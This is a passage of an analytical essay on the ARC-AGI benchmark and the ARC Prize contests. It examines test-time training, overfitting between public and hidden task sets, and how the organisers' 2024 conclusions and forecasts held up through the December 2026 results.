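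Gains outside ARC are smaller. The revised version of the MIT study, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2025), added BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, mostly in words. With ten examples per task, test-time training raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2025) analysed a simplified model mathematically and also tested a model that classifies rows of tables. In the table test, test-time training cut the number of examples needed by a factor of three to five.

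In MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning*, Akyürek called the method "genuine learning" and said models can't do this on their own after release. That fits Chollet's objection to frozen weights. But the MIT system discards what it learns after each puzzle, so solving 400 puzzles doesn't make it better at the next one.

### Why did the MIT score fall on hidden tasks?

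The method took about 12 hours on an A100 processor for 100 tasks, too long for Kaggle's slower hardware, so the MIT group joined the Cornell researchers on the public leaderboard. Their score fell 15.3 points, from 62.8% on the public evaluation set to 47.5% on the semi-private set. Chollet and colleagues treat a gap of more than 10 points as a sign of overfitting.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, which is nearly three times its standard error of about 5.5 points. But the measurement is too imprecise to show that the true gap exceeds 10 points.

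The semi-private tasks may be harder, as the organisers suspected, and the ARChitects' results support this. One version of their system solved 72.5% of 100 public evaluation tasks kept out of its training, but their contest system scored 56.0% on the semi-private set. However, Berman's score fell by only five points between the same two sets, and Greenblatt's rose by one. Harder tasks therefore probably explain only part of the drop, unless they are harder mainly for systems that predict grids directly.

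Some of the remaining drop may come from how the researchers developed their system. Akyürek and colleagues chose their augmentations and training settings using 80 of the 400 public tasks, and they acknowledge that this could have biased the results. The ARChitects also used public tasks to compare design choices, so their drop could have the same cause. Another possible cause is that Llama's training data included answers to the public tasks, but the original Llama model did extremely badly on those tasks, so it can't simply have been reproducing memorized answers.

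The drop also weakens the MIT study's claim to match average human performance, which is based only on the public tasks. The 47.5% score better indicates performance on new puzzles, but there is no human average to compare it with.

### How much the gains depend on preparation

All three teams trained their models on ARC-like puzzles long before the test. Cole and Osman call this "indispensable" for the best results. They say it teaches the model basic expectations, such as preferring simple rules and checking a rule against every pair, so that it doesn't have to learn them during a few minutes of test-time training. In the ARChitects' 2025 system, prior training of the 8-billion-parameter model took 98 hours on an H100 processor, and test-time training took 51 seconds per task on a cheaper one. With prior training alone, the system scored only 18.3%, so it was not just reusing rules from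 that training.

More preparation did not always help. Akyürek and colleagues found that adding puzzles written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o lowered the score after test-time training by 5%. A model's score before test-time training was also a poor predictor of its score afterwards. The ARChitects' 71.6% with RE-ARC alone suggests that a model can do well without artificial puzzles designed to cover new rules, as long as it gets plenty of practice on the 400 public training tasks. ARC Prize reported early success in 2025 with very small networks that do all their important task-specific training at test time.

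The augmentations are also a form of preparation, because people chose them. Rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours produces another valid puzzle, and the researchers used that fact in the training data, the search and the choice of answers. Most problems don't have such symmetries. A paragraph of English can't be rotated or reflected, so applying the full method to language would require someone to find other changes that preserve the right answer.

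## The technical report's conclusions and how they have held up

The organisers published their technical report on 6 December 2024, the day they announced the winners. In it, Chollet and colleagues drew general conclusions about what a system needs to solve ARC and predicted how AI companies would adopt the contest's methods. Some of these claims were already doubtful when they were published, and o3's results made another outdated two weeks later.

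### Frozen models and the 11% ceiling

Chollet and colleagues wrote that the best systems that directly predicted grids all used test-time training, and that no such system with fixed weights scored above 11%. They concluded that a model whose weights stay fixed after training cannot generalise to new tasks.

The report's 11% figure for models without test-time training was too low even then. The ARC Prize leaderboard showed 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 18% for o1-preview on the semi-private set, and both models answered directly with frozen weights. Cole and Osman later reported 18% on the private set for a LongT5 model that used voting but no test-time training. These scores were still far below the 55.5% achieved with test-time training, so the error does little to weaken the report's conclusion.

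OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained this version on three-quarters of the public training tasks. The test-time training systems had also been trained on ARC tasks, but unlike them, o3 did not update its weights during the test. A different version, which OpenAI released in April 2025, scored 53% at its medium setting.

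o3 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long working before it answers. On the puzzle with red and blue cells, such a model might guess that red cells gain yellow neighbours on every side, check the guess against a second demonstration pair, notice that only the corners change, and correct itself. Everything it writes becomes part of its input. Its final answer can therefore depend on what it has worked out about this one puzzle, although its weights are the same as before.

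Chollet replied that this was adaptation too. When ARC Prize announced the o3 result, he argued that earlier language models could only fetch and apply programs they had memorised, whereas o3 seemed to search through possible chains of reasoning, which he regarded as programs in ordinary language. He was guessing at the mechanism, since OpenAI had not published it. The reply is reasonable, but it concedes much of his earlier position. In June he had objected to frozen weights as such, but after o3 he claimed only that a system has to adapt to each task in some way.

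That weaker claim has good support from ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of puzzles that replaced ARC-AGI-1 in 2025. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) cites ARC Prize's measurements of Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model that scored 22.8% on the semi-private tasks at low reasoning effort and 42.4% at very high effort. The weights were the same both times, so the difference must come from the extra work on each puzzle.

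Nguyen and Trinh also ran several systems on the contest's hardware, four Nvidia L4 processors, for at most 12 hours. Their best version of a 4-billion-parameter model that retrains on each puzzle averaged 33.06% on the semi-private tasks. Without retraining on the test puzzles, Qwen3.8-27B scored 44.03%, and a larger Qwen model with a tool for checking programs scored 56.67%. The reasoning models are much larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of test-time training, but it shows that a team with a small budget can now do better with a frozen model than with the method that won in 2024.

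### Did the best systems need both programs and direct prediction?

Li and colleagues provided the best evidence for combining induction and transduction. They trained two models with the same architecture on the same artificial puzzles. The induction model learned to write a Python program for each puzzle, and the transduction model learned to write the output grid. The induction model was better at exact calculations and at rules that combine several steps, while the transduction model was better at fuzzier visual patterns. Since the architecture and training puzzles were the same, the form of the answer must account for most of the difference.

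Chollet and colleagues wrote that all the top scores came from combining the two approaches, that the best entries using only one scored around 40%, and that "only an ensemble of both" could compete. Their four examples were Akyürek's group, Berman, the ARChitects and Barbadillo.

Two of the four systems did not combine the approaches. The ARChitects say their 2024 system predicted grids without program search, while Berman writes in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that his system relied on Python functions instead. These two systems scored 53.5% and 53.6% on hidden tasks. The two that did combine the approaches scored 47.5% and 40%.

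A top score in 2024 did not require a combination of approaches, though combining them did help the MIT group.

Programs were harder to use on ARC-AGI-2. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes about three months of work by two people, which ended with a score of 1.67% on the semi-private tasks. Berman stopped using Python for the new puzzles because many of their rules were too awkward to express in code. His second system evolves instructions in plain English, and a language model applies them to the grids. It does not clearly belong to either approach, since the rule is explicit but a neural network carries it out.

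Stronger models have had more success with code. Imbue (2026), an AI company, evolved programs with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 34.0% to 61.4%. The earlier attempts therefore probably struggled with Python partly because of the models writing it.

Some newer evidence also supports mixing methods. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program search with no neural network and combined it with NVARC, the winning system of 2025. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which they offer as evidence that it beats either part alone. But Nguyen and Trinh got an average of 28.96% from NVARC's released model and found that repeated runs of such systems typically vary by about two points, so the combined system's 2.6-point lead over that average could easily be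 luck.

### Was massive computing power unnecessary?

The top scores on the two 2024 leaderboards were nearly the same, even though the public leaderboard's budget was a thousand times larger. Chollet and colleagues took this as a sign that "massive compute may not be necessary in order to beat ARC-AGI".

The thousandfold figure exaggerates the difference, which is 200 to 1 per task. As Berman notes, the $10,000 on the public leaderboard had to cover 500 tasks, or $20 each. The $10 of computing on Kaggle covered 100 tasks, or 10 cents each. Neither figure includes the cost of training the models beforehand.

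A bigger problem is that the teams used different methods on different hidden tasks. Running the ARChitects' system on the semi-private set dealt with the tasks, but not with the methods. If a cheap method matches an expensive one, that shows that the choice of method matters. It doesn't show how much either would gain from a larger budget. For that, it is better to look at the same model with less and more computing:

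| Model | Tasks | Less computing | More computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 22.8% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with Imbue's program search | ARC-AGI-2, public | 34.0% | 61.4% |
| Kimi K2.5, with Imbue's program search | ARC-AGI-2, public | 12.1% | 34.0% |

Every model scored much higher with more computing. In the last two rows, the extra computing came with a new procedure, so we can't attribute the whole gain to computing. o3 needed 172 times as much computing to score 12 more points.

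Costs have also fallen quickly. In February, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reported the highest verified score at the time, 72.9% on the semi-private tasks, at $38.99 per task. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72 per task. By the end of the year, a contest entry had scored 91.25% on the private tasks within Kaggle's limits. ARC Prize had by then put the cost of the winning run under the 2025 limits at $0.20 per task.

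The low running costs of some contest systems exclude the expense of training the models they start from, which large companies built. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* is a better example of doing without massive computing. Vakde trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, using the training puzzles and the demonstration pairs of the test puzzles. The model scored 44% on the public evaluation set, but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The organisers were right that a good method can replace a great deal of computing, but the closeness of the two leaderboards was poor evidence for it.

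### The flaws in ARC-AGI-1

Chollet and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their own benchmark. They concluded that many of its tasks were of little use for measuring general intelligence, because the brute-force entries of 2020 had together solved 49% of the private tasks.

The technical report overstates one detail when it describes 49% as a score that brute force could already have achieved in 2020. That figure is the share of tasks solved by at least one 2020 entry, so achieving it would have required knowing which entry was right on each task. The best single brute-force entry up to 2024 scored 40%. Still, MindsAI's record score of 55.5% in 2024 guarantees only that it solved about six or seven tasks that no 2020 entry had solved.

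Another worry was that the same 100 hidden tasks had been used in four contests, and that Kaggle and the earlier organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on them. Each score can reveal a little about the tasks. If a team changes only how its program handles diagonal lines and its score goes up by one, a hidden task probably involves diagonal lines. Over thousands of entries, competitors could fit their systems to tasks they had never seen.

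The ARChitects' results show no sign that this inflated their score, since they did slightly better on the semi-private set than on the private one. But each set has only 100 tasks, so this comparison could miss an effect of several points. The sets may also differ in difficulty, which was the third flaw the organisers acknowledged.

ARC-AGI-2 addressed all three. It has public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 tasks each, and the organisers tried to make the sets equally hard. Competitors see their semi-private scores during the contest, while the final ranking uses the private set. To resist brute force, the tasks may apply several interacting rules at once, require steps that depend on earlier ones, change the rule according to a cue in the grid, or define a symbol within the puzzle. For example, a small legend in one corner might show which shape should take which colour.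 The version of o3 that scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

### NVARC and the refinement loop

The winning entry in 2025 again used test-time training, but the tasks were harder and the winning score was much lower. NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, came first with 24.03% on the private set. The ARChitects scored 16.5% and MindsAI 12.6%.

NVARC built on the ARChitects' 2024 design. According to Nguyen and Trinh, it used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a vocabulary of only 16 tokens. The team trained it on 3.26 million examples from about 104,500 puzzles, roughly 90% of them artificial. For each test puzzle, the released version trains a fresh LoRA adapter on 128 augmented copies of the demonstrations. It then searches for candidate grids much as the ARChitects' system did, but ranks them by how often they appear as well as by their estimated probability. NVIDIA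 said that long reasoning would not fit Kaggle's time limit, so the team focused on generating training puzzles in advance.

It is hard to say how much of the score came from retraining on each puzzle. Nguyen and Trinh compared the released model with and without retraining on two samples. With retraining, it solved 6 of 30 artificial tasks instead of 2, and 3 of 18 public evaluation inputs instead of 2. Both results suggest that retraining helps, but the samples are far too small to measure the effect.

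The organisers now saw test-time training as one example of a "refinement loop", in which a system makes an attempt, gets feedback and improves on it. ARC Prize (2025) called 2025 the year of the refinement loop. Test-time training refines a model's weights, while Berman's systems refine programs or instructions. The startup Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% by querying the model repeatedly in such a loop. The idea describes the successful systems well, but it covers so many methods that it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

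In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), their technical report on that year's contest, the organisers also raised a new concern about overfitting, that models could do well because their training had covered this kind of puzzle thoroughly, even if they had never seen the hidden tasks. When the organisers tested a Gemini 3 model, its reasoning matched digits to the standard ARC colours although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so the model must have seen ARC data in training.

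An experiment by Nguyen and Trinh fits this warning. They trained NVARC's model further on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks, and its average score on the semi-private set rose from 28.96% to 31.72%. They also built 95,993 artificial tasks from 12,000 rules, but no model trained on these did better than the one trained on real tasks alone. Familiarity with ARC's style seems to have helped more than practice with many new rules. However, the artificial tasks may have been poor practice because they looked unlike real ones. Each input had exactly six colours and a colour key along its border, and most outputs were much smaller than their inputs.

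### The forecasts about adoption

Chollet and colleagues predicted that every frontier AI system would adopt program synthesis and related forms of test-time search within 12 to 24 months. If long reasoning counts as search, as Chollet argued after o3, the prediction has largely come true, sooner than they expected. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 through extended reasoning, at $13.62 per task.

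The case is weaker for program synthesis in the strict sense. Some of the best results came from outside companies that built a search around someone else's model. Imbue's system reached 95.1% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, for $8.71 per task. *Think Through a Bottleneck* cautions that the models behind these scores may have seen the public evaluation tasks in training. The results show that program search works well with frontier models, but not that every company has built it into its own models.

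The organisers expected test-time training to have a slower start because it is harder to build into a commercial product. They thought "it, or a derivative" would become popular from 2026. The examples from ARC are still mostly research and contest systems. For instance, *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that uses a LongT5 model of about 200 million parameters, more than 2.3 million artificial tasks and LoRA training at test time.

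NVARC illustrates the practical obstacle. Its test-time training takes between 3 and 15 minutes per puzzle on an L4 processor, and a commercial service would have to repeat that for every new problem and keep each user's weights separate. Companies have found other ways to carry information forward. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, under the standard test conditions, and 100% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. This could be called a derivative of test-time training, but with a definition that broad, the forecast about test-time training would hardly differ from the one about search.

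### The results of December 2026

Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the results ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, according to Faisal. Tufa Labs, the company Cole and Osman had joined after the 2024 contest, came second. Chen's score on the 120 tasks has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it is unlikely to have passed the threshold by luck. All the winning systems are open source and run offline.

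It is unclear from the winners' scores whether test-time training still mattered. Faisal credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which could mean retraining on each puzzle, reasoning with frozen weights, or both. In Nguyen and Trinh's experiments, the best frozen reasoning model beat the best retrained model by more than 23 points, which suggests that frozen reasoning models were the more promising route on the contest's hardware. But that frozen model still scored almost 35 points below Chen, so the winners must have done something that neither of those two models did.
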